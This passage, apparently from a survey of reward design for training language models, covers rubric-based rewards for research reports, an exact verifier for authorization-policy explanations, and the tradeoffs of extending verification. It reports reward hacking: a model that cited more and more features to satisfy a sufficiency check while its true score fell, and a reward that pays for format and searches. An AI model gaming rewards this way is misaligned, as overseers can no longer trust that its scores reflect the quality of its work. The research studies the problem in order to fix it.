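Rubrics from the loop correctly identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 74.0% for the best existing method. They also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons after reinforcement learning. But no oracle can prove a rubric sound, so a model under training may still find an answer that the attacker missed.

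### Research reports

Rewards for research reports combine several of these weaknesses. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a reward that weights a rubric at 0.5, format at 0.2, citation quality at 0.2 and sufficient use of search tools at 0.1. A well-formatted report with good citations and enough searches would get half the maximum reward even if it met none of the rubric's criteria. The designer could avoid this by requiring correct format for any reward and giving none for searching itself.

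The labels are a harder problem, because an expert may need days to work out what a good report should conclude. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model writes the grading criteria from the facts in a report that an earlier model run generated. The criteria check for the particular methods, papers and data in that report. If that report missed the best evidence, a better report can lose marks for relying on that evidence. New criteria written from the same report would miss the same evidence, just as new trains drawn from the same faulty records would repeat the records' errors.

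Citations are the easiest part of a report to check. A program can test whether a cited paper exists, and a judge can compare a claim with the passage it cites. A designer can test the judge by pairing the claim with an unrelated passage, which the judge should reject. These checks don't show whether the report includes the evidence that matters.

### Turning a policy into an exact check

In some domains, a program can score the reasons for an answer exactly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses authorization policies, which are rules that allow or block an action such as a software agent's use of a tool. In the main setting, ten features describe each request, including the tool, the target domain and the user's role. The features have 124,416 combinations, few enough for a computer to tabulate the decision for each.

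A model explains one decision by citing features, and the exact score works as follows:

1. Hold the cited features fixed and let all the others vary. If the decision never changes, the cited features are sufficient.
2. Find every minimal sufficient set, meaning a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed.
3. Compute precision, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal set.
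4. Compute recall, the largest share of any one minimal set that the explanation cites.
5. Combine them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and subtract penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision.

Suppose the policy blocked a request because of three features. An explanation that cites exactly those three features scores 1. One that also cites five irrelevant features has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.55. A check that tests only for sufficiency gives both explanations full marks. Like the long rule about train0, an explanation that cites every feature doesn't show which ones matter.

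Before training, the researchers measured how often each of several weaker verifiers preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier. The model's exact score at the start was 0.731.

| Verifier | Selection error | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
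| Right decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |

A check of the decision alone does no better than chance at separating faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, since both usually state the right decision. It also gave the model almost nothing to learn from, because in 137 of 150 steps all the answers in the group earned the same reward. The sufficiency check did more damage. In one run its own score reached 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667, and the model went from citing about six features to seven or eight.

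In a single run, a language model acted as the verifier by reading the explanations and picking out the features they cited. It did no measurable harm, and the run ended at 0.865, but this task was much narrower than scoring an essay. In a second implementation, training against the sufficiency check lowered the final score relative to exact training in all ten runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the first. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

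To see what real policies require, they converted 14 public ones. These policies were already in formal languages, so nobody had to interpret legal or medical prose. The work still involved several kinds of simplification:

- Numbers, dates and text patterns became categories. A streaming service's rule about children's bedtime became a yes-or-no feature, which is "yes" between 21:00 and 06:00.
- Relationships between people and objects became yes-or-no features, such as whether a user owns a photo.
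- Adjustable settings got fixed values, such as a maximum of 1 gigabyte of memory.
- Some conditions disappeared. One policy on user accounts lost its rules about groups and an alternative way of proving that a program doesn't run with full privileges.

The researchers recorded every simplification, tested all the resulting combinations and traced at least three cases per policy by hand against the original. The score is exact for the converted policy, but an explanation that depends on a dropped condition can be right about the original and still lose marks. The converted policies were also too easy to train on. Most decisions had only one or two relevant features. Even with the exact reward, 85 of 150 steps gave no signal.

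### Whether to extend verification

The policy experiment supports making more of the open domain checkable. Exact rewards improved explanations on policies the model hadn't seen, while rewarding only the decision did not. Better checks also help with rubrics. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the strong judge cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95. Rewards for checkable constraints can also improve other abilities. Models trained with CALIF beat their original versions in 40 of 45 comparisons on three rubric-based benchmarks, though models trained with the verifier reward alone did so in only 14.

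The opposing argument is that rewarding the checkable part of a task makes the rest worse, even when the check makes no mistakes. A program can count five numbers perfectly, yet training against such programs lowered answer quality by a third. The loss was largest for constraints on individual words, where the verifier reward also brought the largest gains. Published scores can add to the pressure to optimize for the checkable part. According to Yoon and colleagues, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint scores, so a developer can rise in its ranking while the answers get worse.

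An exact score can also favor one quality at the expense of another. On the real policies, the model that had learned to cite nearly everything got the highest combined score of any version, 0.779, although its precision tied for the lowest. Because each policy had so few features, high recall made up for the irrelevant ones it cited. The calculation was correct, but which explanations scored best depended on how the designer chose to combine precision and recall.

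The two positions differ on whether improving the checked part makes the unchecked part worse, and the answer varies by task. Under the same kind of weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Judges without a rubric also preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. The researchers suggest that the model may have worked the extra material into the text instead of appending it, but they leave the cause open. For a new task, a short test run scored on criteria outside the reward can show whether the unchecked part gets worse, and 50 steps were enough to show this in the medical runs.
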